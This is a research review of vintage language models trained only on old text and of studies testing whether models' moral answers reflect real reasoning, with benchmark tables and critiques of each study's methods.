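In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

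They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but many of those questions were about things nobody knew in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Old newspapers and law reports therefore seem to teach basic English and simple numeracy about as well as the web does.

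Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. They put a few example programs in the prompt, allowed 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program the vintage models wrote was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

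In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Recall is an unlikely explanation here, though it is always a possible one when a modern model passes a programming test. But the solution differs from the example by one character, and a model with 100 attempts may find it by trying small changes. Testing many pairs of inverse functions, with one attempt at each, would show whether talkie can reliably work out which operation to reverse.

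The team planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. In June, the project's page (talkie-lm) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed only the base model, a conversational version and the modern twin. Researchers were still using the 13-billion-parameter models in September.

### Test questions in another century's English

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a vintage model with an earlier cutoff. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. The researchers compared it with talkie and two modern models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

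| Base model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM matched GPT-2 XL on the hard science questions, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of reasoning ability, but both models scored only about 3 percentage points above guessing. Talkie's score of 35.6% is better evidence that a model can learn some school science from old text.

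The wording of the questions also put the vintage models at a disadvantage. To measure this, the researchers removed HellaSwag questions that depended on modern life and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite others in 19th-century prose. For example, "baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Base model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
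| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie fell from 15 points on the modern questions to less than 2 on the rewritten ones. The comparison is not exact, because the rewritten set had 2,048 questions and the modern one had 5,362. Still, much of a vintage model's apparent weakness in common sense may come from unfamiliarity with modern English.

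### Bad scans and different subjects

Old text also contains more errors, because everything in talkie's collection had to be transcribed from paper and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes with old print. Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computation, the machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of the human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software built on language models makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would defeat the purpose of a vintage model.

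The two collections also differ in subject matter. Web pages include school lessons, quizzes and program code, while talkie's text has a lot of patents and case law. Levine and colleagues suspect that subject matter and scan quality both contribute to talkie's lower scores, but don't know how much.

A cutoff date alone need not harm a model much. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They performed nearly as well as leading open models of similar size with no date limit, though they trailed on several tests. A 1930 cutoff removes more knowledge than a 2013 cutoff, but the result suggests that the condition and subject matter of talkie's text may explain a good part of its deficit.

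To separate these effects, researchers could train another twin on web text with the same mix of subjects as talkie's collection and scanning errors added at the same rate. Any remaining difference between that twin and talkie would be better evidence about the effect of the text's age, but it wouldn't measure the effect of breadth.

### When the text really ends

Some text from after the cutoff date always seems to get into the training data. An earlier talkie model with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter model can give a few details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to their source's dating of periodicals. The source dated some volumes by the year their series began, so a volume that discussed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed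 a filter meant to exclude text from after 1913.

To measure how much later text had leaked into the training data, researchers asked the models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information, including the year, for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and almost none after it. When the year did not have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. Under the strict standard, TypewriterLM's best version got 6.2% of the earlier events right and 0.1% of the later ones. But TypewriterLM recalls so few of the events it was meant to read about that it would also fail to recall most of what leaked, so the 0.1% is weak evidence of how much later text is in its collection.

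Alex Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, faced a harder version of this problem with classical Chinese because the available collections don't give dates of publication. He first dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection had little text from after 1644 but included twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names that ended with the one current in 1840, it correctly predicted the start of the next name.

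Liu then had a language model date the books again and trained Lüshi-1840, a model with 983 million parameters, on 12,262 of them. To test the cutoff, he used a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled after 1914. He measured the model's surprisal, which is the training loss in bits per character. Some passages are hard for any model to predict, so he divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%. For other modern general-purpose models, the ratio changed by no more than about 1%.

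His most useful experiment compared two smaller models trained on the same text, except that one also had 34.3 million characters of court records and books from the later period, an increase of 2.7%. This addition cut the rise in surprisal from 33% to 16%. The two models' results were almost the same for events before the 1820s, when the added records begin, and differed from then on. This is good evidence that a model's predictions about a period depend on whether its training text includes sources on that period.

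The same study shows how hard it is to certify that a collection contains no later material. Liu searched the corrected collection for such material and found, among other things, 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the model would have detected this material.

### How well the models represent their period

A model that knows nothing about the world after 1930 may still be a poor guide to how people wrote or thought before then. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 might have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's real answer gave Indians much of the credit, while one of the wrong answers came from a report by the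 colonial government.

The researchers scored models in two ways. For open models, they checked whether the real answer had a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also had models write their own answers, which Claude models compared with the real ones. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | Method | Filling in missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
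| talkie, base | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Modern twin | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| talkie, conversational | Own answer | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Own answer | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie did better than its web-trained twin in every category, as one would expect if training text shapes the probabilities a model assigns. Part of this advantage comes from style. A web-trained model may give a genuine Victorian sentence a low probability because of its phrasing, even if the model has learned the idea the sentence expresses.

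*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a clear example of this effect on style, using models trained on Polish text from 1918 or earlier. When given text in an old spelling, the largest of these models switched to the modern form in 3% of the cases counted, while two modern Polish models did so in 45% and 77%.

When the models wrote their own answers, GPT-6 Astra did far better than talkie. GPT-6 Astra is a leading commercial model trained to reason before it answers, so the result doesn't show that web text is the better source on the nineteenth century. But a model can evidently imitate the past even if it knows about the present. Even the best models scored about 71 for writing in context, on a scale where a genuine answer averages 90. Underwood and colleagues found that these models tended to exaggerate the period, for example by making female characters too pious.

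Talkie was also less accurate at writing for a particular year. Its conversational version sounded 12.6 years too modern on average, compared with 4 years for GPT-6 Astra. The historian Benjamin Breen describes talkie as "floating in time" in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. Its training text covers many decades and many kinds of writer, so its answer to a question with no stated speaker comes from some mixture of them and shouldn't be treated as what people thought in 1930.

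### Measured opinions

Few studies have measured vintage models' moral views. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with GPT-5.5 on 12 subjects, including contraception, the death penalty and same-sex relations. They turned survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her, and sampled 25 answers from each model.

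The two models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie described hitting a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriages between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

Ten out of 12 overstates how much the models disagree about morality in general, because the researchers chose disputed subjects. Four came from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972, and for these the researchers favoured questions on which public opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose between two options. As with other forced choices, its answers may look firmer than they would in conversation.

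Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's answers with the oldest available Gallup polls on eight of the subjects. The answers matched the majority view on five. Tossing a coin would produce at least five matches 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that talkie's answers reflect public opinion of its day. The polls were also taken after 1930, by which time some opinions may have changed, and the people who wrote talkie's training text were not typical of the public.

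Post-training may also influence a model's views. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to hold conversations using material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version answered in modern-style lists. Training on another model's output might also pass on that model's views, as it did when Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on another model's answers to mathematics problems. Yakura and colleagues describe their historical model as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as not instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear whether post-training affects their results.

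TypewriterLM's developers tried to avoid the problem by limiting each training answer to words from the historical source passage and a short list of common function words. They still warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in, and that such leaks are hard to detect.

A better experiment would put the same moral questions to the base versions of talkie and its modern twin. Yakura and colleagues suggest using the twin because it removes the differences in size and design. Until then, the results suggest that old text produces old views, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to the text. If talkie's answer about marriage isn't mature, the results also count against the idea that wide reading is enough to produce a mature moral outlook. A defender of that idea could reply that talkie is too small to have learned mature judgement, which the twin would also help to test.

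*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) measured attitudes decade by decade by giving existing models further training on 593 works of fiction from 1950 to 2019. The models portrayed women in leadership roles 8% of the time after training on books from the 1950s and 22% after training on books from the 2010s. The increase was not steady, as the figure fell to 4% before rising to 12% in the 1990s. Unlike vintage models, these models had already learned from modern text, so the experiment shows that period fiction can shift their portrayals, but not what a model would learn from that fiction alone.

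Other claims about vintage models' views haven't yet been supported by measurements. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say in *History LLMs* that their Ranke-4B models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of a period more reliably than modern models with special prompts. They give no figures for this but say that detailed results will follow. The developers of talkie, TypewriterLM and Lüshi-1840 all warn that their models may produce offensive text. These warnings are sensible, but they don't show how often this happens. A shocking quotation doesn't show it either, because the same quotation could come from a model that makes a racist remark once in a thousand answers or from one that does so every time.

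People may take a vintage model's answers as evidence about the past. In Yakura and colleagues' main experiment, 121 people talked to talkie and tried to predict its moral judgements. Afterwards, their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, compared with a fall from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that talkie's answers do not establish what people believed in 1930.

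### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test for a vintage model, which is to train it only on text up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was in print by 1911. He had published special relativity and argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity accounts for this figure and predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911. A model could therefore pass by deriving equations that give both numbers, which can be checked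 without judging whether its prose sounds like Einstein's.

A pass would be strong evidence that a model can reason its way to something its training text does not contain. But the text would have to be much cleaner than any vintage collection so far. *Annalen der Physik*, the journal that published Einstein's full account in 1916, began in 1799, so the dating error that Luo and colleagues found could let that article into the collection. The collection would also need a lot of German physics, which talkie and TypewriterLM lack.

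Researchers could also introduce the answer themselves. Asking whether gravity might be the curvature of spacetime would supply the central idea. If they run a million attempts and look for one that resembles Einstein's theory, they are using modern knowledge to find it. They could avoid this by using only evidence from before 1912, such as Mercury's orbit, to choose among the attempts. Post-training would need the same care, because modern worked solutions or a modern judge could teach the model later physics.

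Even a clean pass wouldn't show that breadth was responsible, since a model trained only on physics and mathematics might do just as well.

A failure would be harder to interpret. TypewriterLM barely beats guessing on hard school science questions, so we could not infer from its failure what a stronger model could learn from the same period's text. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory. Failure on easier discoveries would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions and ideas from just after talkie's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. If a vintage model could reproduce many modest advances but repeatedly failed when a problem required a new concept, that would be some evidence of a limit on its reasoning.

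## Judging whether mature-sounding moral answers come from mature reasoning

Talkie's old-fashioned moral answers are a poor guide to those of today's assistants. In UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May discusses studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

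### The argument from wide reading

People often judge badly because they don't know enough. They may never have met anyone like the people their choice affects, or heard the best objection to their own view. Reading can help with both. A language model has trained on novels, court judgments, moral philosophy and many accounts of family quarrels, so by this argument it should judge at least as well as a well-read adult.

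But the same text also teaches a model how mature judgement sounds. In advice columns and ethics essays, writers consider several sides, admit doubt and appeal to dignity or rights. A model can lower its training loss by learning these habits, whether or not it learns to work out which consideration matters most in a particular case.

May distinguishes moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them based on the morally relevant considerations. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Discerning What Matters*, using an example from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

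The reply doesn't prove that models lack competence, because predicting what a wise person would say about an unfamiliar case may require some ability to judge it. A competent model and a good mimic would both give polished answers to a familiar case, so telling them apart requires cases where their answers would differ.

### Kohlberg's six stages

Psychologists who study moral development have often scored people's reasons instead of their verdicts. Starting in the 1950s, Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about stories such as the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted their reasons into six stages and held that people pass through them in order, though many never reach the last two.

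In stages 1 and 2, people appeal to punishment and self-interest. They might say Heinz should not steal because he would go to prison, or that he should because he needs his wife. In stage 3, they appeal to what others expect of a good husband, and in stage 4, to the law and the social order. In stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called post-conventional, they judge the law itself. At stage 5, they might argue that a fair social contract would put the right to life above property, and at stage 6, that every human life has equal worth, whatever any society has agreed. A person can argue for or against the theft at any stage.

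The best-known objection to Kohlberg's scheme comes from the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). She pointed out that Kohlberg had built the scheme on interviews with boys, and argued that it undervalues care for particular people, which it tends to place at stage 3. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review found few differences between men's and women's scores, but care could be as mature as abstract justice even if both sexes score equally.

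Another difficulty is that the top of the scale may describe the values of educated city-dwellers. John Snarey's 1985 review of studies from 27 countries found hardly any stage 5 reasoning in traditional village societies. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and find reasons for it afterwards. If so, the stage of someone's reasons is weak evidence of how they judge. Stage 6 was also so rare in interviews that Kohlberg and his colleagues dropped it from their scoring manual.

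### Thirteen models and six famous dilemmas

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem. They asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. Language models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

| Stage | Appeals to | Models' responses | Typical for people |
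|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Others' expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Social contract and rights | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' responses and about 20% of people's. Model size made little difference. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and all 13 models averaged between 5.00 and 6.00.

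Kasat and colleagues measured the gap between models and people by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. At stage 4, for example, M is (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30. Over all six stages, the first sum is 0.371 and the second is 0.340, and the divergence is their average, about 0.36 bits.

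The paper gives an average of 0.71 across the models. One caption puts every model above 0.60, but another gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76. An average over separate models can exceed the pooled figure, but 0.71 bits would require nearly every model to give all its answers at a single stage. Some of the published values may be square roots of the divergence, a common alternative measure. The average stage is also inconsistent, at 5.12 from the pooled table and 5.38 from the 13 separate averages. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the models' answers are clearly concentrated at the top of the scale.

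The human column is also approximate. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment as a source for it, but participants in that experiment chose whose lives a self-driving car should spare, and the researchers did not sort their reasons into stages.

Kasat and colleagues thought two further results counted against real reasoning. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Some models also showed what the researchers call moral decoupling, giving reasons at stage 5 or 6 for choices that fit stage 3 or 4 better. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B did this most, and the large reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B did it least. Across all models, though, reasons and choices were strongly associated (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect association).

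### Whether this is "moral ventriloquism"

Kasat and colleagues hypothesise that alignment training (post-training towards approved behaviour) has taught models the language of mature reasoning without the development behind it. They call this "moral ventriloquism" and say their evidence supports the hypothesis but does not prove it.

The judges were post-trained models, which may rate a response at a high stage because it uses principled language. Three judges gave average stages of 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47, but similar averages don't show that the judges agreed on individual responses, or that a human expert would have agreed with them. The dilemmas are also famous. Textbooks print the Heinz dilemma with a sample answer for each stage, so a model's training text may have shown which answers count as the most mature. This problem, where the training text contains test questions or their answers,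 is called contamination.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, reduced the problems of model judges and memorized answers. They wrote 88 new dilemmas for teachers, gave them to 14 models in English and Chinese, and had nine human experts vote on whether each answer was pre-conventional, conventional or post-conventional. The models still did well at abstract moral reasoning, though they struggled with emotionally complex situations. Those two problems therefore can't fully explain the models' high stages. But a language model helped write the dilemmas, and human experts can also mistake a mature style for mature reasoning.

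The comparison with human development is a weak argument for ventriloquism. Kasat and colleagues expected real moral reasoning to improve with scale and settle around stage 4, as it does in most adults. But a machine doesn't have to develop the way a child does. A chess program can play well without ever making typical beginner's mistakes, and a language model learns from adults' writing from the start. Much of the writing about these dilemmas comes from philosophers and psychologists, so a model that imitated it accurately would often give post-conventional reasons.

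Giving answers at similar moral stages across dilemmas doesn't show that a model ignores the differences between the dilemmas. Someone who believes firmly in individual rights may appeal to rights in all six and still reach different verdicts. Kasat and colleagues report consistency scores (intraclass correlations) above 0.90 for every model, but the method in their appendix would produce a single score for the whole group. That score would measure whether the models rank in the same order from one dilemma to the next.

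Moral decoupling, a mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its choice, could be better evidence, because a competent judge's reasons should support the verdict. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so the choice to steal or not to steal has no stage. A clearer case would be a model that argues that life matters more than property and then advises Heinz not to steal the drug that could save his wife. To find such cases, raters would have to judge whether the stated reasons support the choice, without assigning a stage to either.

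The evidence that alignment training is responsible is weaker still. The type of training had no significant main effect on the stage (p = 0.065), and all 13 models had been through post-training, so the study could only compare different kinds of it. Kasat and colleagues treat Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial control because its training involved less moral feedback, and say it had lower stage scores, but its average of 5.33 was higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. The Coder model's moral vocabulary was sparser, which suggests that post-training affects the wording. Post-training can certainly change the values a model expresses, but putting the same dilemmas to base models would show whether the high stages were there before it.

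The study gives good reason not to treat a high Kohlberg score as proof of mature reasoning. It doesn't show that the models lack such reasoning, because a model that reasoned well could have produced most of the same results.

### New cases with irrelevant detail

Better tests need cases that the models have not read about. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations mostly check whether a model's judgement matches people's. Kilov and colleagues also object that the usual short scenarios contain little except the morally important facts, so the model doesn't have to find them.

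Two experiments tested how much this matters. In the first, six models and members of the public responded to 12 published scenarios. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. A separate group of 590 people compared the answers in pairs. None of the models did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and four did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

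The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and contained little morally loaded language. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coefficient for this task fell from 0.14 to −0.35. A coefficient of β corresponds to a 1/(1 + e^−β) chance of beating the human answer, so Claude's chance fell from 53% to 41%. No model differed significantly from the public at explaining the reasons or reaching a conclusion.

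Finding what matters in an untidy story therefore seems to be a separate skill from discussing it well. But the second experiment used scenarios that were both newer and more cluttered with irrelevant detail, so it can't separate the effect of losing memorized answers from the effect of distraction. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each scenario, which set a higher standard than an average person's answer would.

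Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Training in philosophy may not improve judgement about everyday cases, or the ordinary people who rated the answers may not have been able to recognise the improvement. If they couldn't, their ratings of the models are also a limited guide to moral skill. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be less easily distracted.

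### Changes that should and should not alter the verdict

Another approach is to change one detail of a case. A competent judge's answer should change only if that detail is morally relevant. May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed this test in *Nature* in 2026, along with adversarial questions that models have not seen before. In UAB Reporter's account of the proposal, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and it doesn't matter whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

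*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested many changes of this kind on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
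| Added persuasion, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55.0% |

The trivial edits had no clear effect, because the models also changed their verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when given the same text again. Moving the instructions changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, though it should not matter either. Four reasoning models did not do much better, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across the different instructions.

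Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions affect the verdict more than the wording of the story does. Their comparison exaggerates the difference because they tested the instructions on a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full collection, over half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those rarely changed (8.9%), while verdicts that blamed everyone changed about half the time. A good human judge would also change their mind more often on close cases.

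The 55% figure needs similar caution. About a fifth of the answers given without instructions contained no verdict, and another model had to infer the verdicts from free text. When two people inferred verdicts for a sample, they agreed on only 66%. Still, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Someone who simply describes a quarrel to an assistant is therefore likely to get a kinder answer than a test with fixed options would suggest.

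Some of the other changes could reasonably alter a verdict. If the narrator admits to behaving this way before, that is evidence about the narrator. A neutral third-person account may also deserve more trust than one from a party to the quarrel. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Replacing his question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of the four models to blame him, although none had before. That could be a reasonable response to his attitude, or a reaction to a phrase that guilty people often use.

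In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages on subjects such as a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before unrelated moral choices. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points compared with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, the reduction was at most 9 points for any model. Most of Llama's change therefore came from adding irrelevant text of any kind, and the unpleasantness had a smaller effect.

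Three of the four models in the main experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. Irrelevant details may sway people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower, though critics question such findings. Being swayed by irrelevant details is a fault in a moral adviser, but it doesn't show that the adviser has no moral judgement.

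Stability alone doesn't show good judgement either. A model that always blames the other party would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details, because its verdict would never change. Suppose a second model changes its verdict in 80 of 100 cases where it should and in 10 of 100 where it should not. The difference of 70 percentage points is evidence that it responds to the relevant facts, while the first model's difference is zero. The studies by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva and by Shaw and colleagues mostly measured unwanted changes, so their results are better evidence of unreliability than of an inability to recognise relevant facts.

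### Grading the reasoning

If several verdicts are defensible, researchers can grade the steps that lead to them. Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, an older test designed for people, tries to separate competence from opinion. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes the test as presenting two dilemmas with 12 statements about each. People score well if they rate arguments by their quality, even when the arguments oppose their own view. But because the test is published, a model's training text may include material about it, and rating arguments is a different skill from constructing them.

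*MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning that models write themselves. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 per scenario. A criterion might require the model to identify a particular person's interests or explain a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to 3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets.

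Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but its results table supports 47.9%. With either figure, the models did much worse at weighing considerations, which is closer to what people mean by mature judgement than avoiding harm is.

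Scores on MoReBench had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22). This may mean that moral reasoning is a separate skill, but 14 models are too few to be sure, because an observed correlation of 0.22 is then compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.67.

Small models often scored higher than larger ones from the same developer, apparently because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria. Correcting for length reversed much of this pattern. The researchers could grade only a summary of the reasoning for some commercial models. Kasat and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually determined its answer. A high score therefore shows that a model can set out the relevant considerations, but not that those considerations determined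 its answer.

### Rewarding good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether training a model to argue better also improves its verdicts. It used a small version of Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program confirmed that each dilemma contained two duties that no action could satisfy together. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and learned to produce arguments like the winners.

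The model judged arguments reasonably well. Given 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated, it picked the one people preferred 78.5% of the time, counting only pairs where the order of the arguments did not change its choice. After training, it wrote more firmly, using "must" and "should" more often. This table shows its results on tests that were not part of the training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
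|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but no better at judging. The strongest evidence is that the model often sided with whoever was narrating, telling each of two people in the same conflict that they were in the right. At least one of those answers must be wrong under any moral theory.

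This is better evidence for something like ventriloquism than the Kohlberg scores are, because the researchers changed the training and measured judgement separately from style. But they tested only one small model, and the training rewarded it for arguing for an assigned theory without asking it to find the best verdict. A larger model, or a reward for recognising which facts should change a verdict, might produce a different result.

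The experiment also changed what the model was rewarded for but left its original training text the same. A direct test of the argument from wide reading would vary the breadth of the training text and compare how well the resulting models respond to relevant changes in new cases.

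## Testing what broader training text adds to reasoning

Researchers testing the effect of breadth have to decide what to vary, because training text can be broad in several ways. For example, a new edition of a school textbook on speed and distance could add more facts, such as the speeds of more trains. It could mention each speed in more contexts, such as a timetable, a news report and a conversation. It could show more methods, solving problems with a graph as well as a formula. Or it could set more problems and solve them all the same way. A researcher can make any one of these changes without adding pages, by cutting repetition elsewhere.

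### The same fact in different contexts

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied the number of contexts and held the amount of text fixed. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of 50 tokens, each of which placed one of 100 facts inside one of 10 templates. A fact was a pair of tokens that always went together. A template set the pattern of the filler tokens and the two positions where the pair appeared.

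Suppose one fact is that Mira lives in Oslo, and the templates are kinds of document, such as letters, police reports and school registers. In the narrowest training set, "Mira" and "Oslo" appear together 900 times, always in letters. In the broadest, they appear together 100 times in each of nine kinds of document. Both sets contain the fact equally often, and both include plenty of police reports about other people. The test is whether a model produces "Oslo" after "Mira" in a kind of document where her name never appeared in its training set.

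Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. In new templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two contexts made severe errors if the fact's position varied between templates, and longer training did not help. If every template put the fact in the same two positions, training on so few contexts delayed recall only slightly, because the fixed positions were a strong cue.

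The best amount of breadth depended on how long training lasted. After about 3,000 steps, models with an intermediate number of contexts per fact had the best recall in new templates. A model that sees Mira only in letters can lower its loss by learning that "Mira" in a letter goes with "Oslo", which doesn't help it recall the fact in a police report. Nine contexts make that shortcut less useful, but each combination of fact and context then appears a ninth as often, and the model takes longer to separate the fact from its surroundings. By about 16,000 steps, the models with the most contexts had caught up. Early on, they had made errors just as often in familiar templates, which suggests they had not finished learning.

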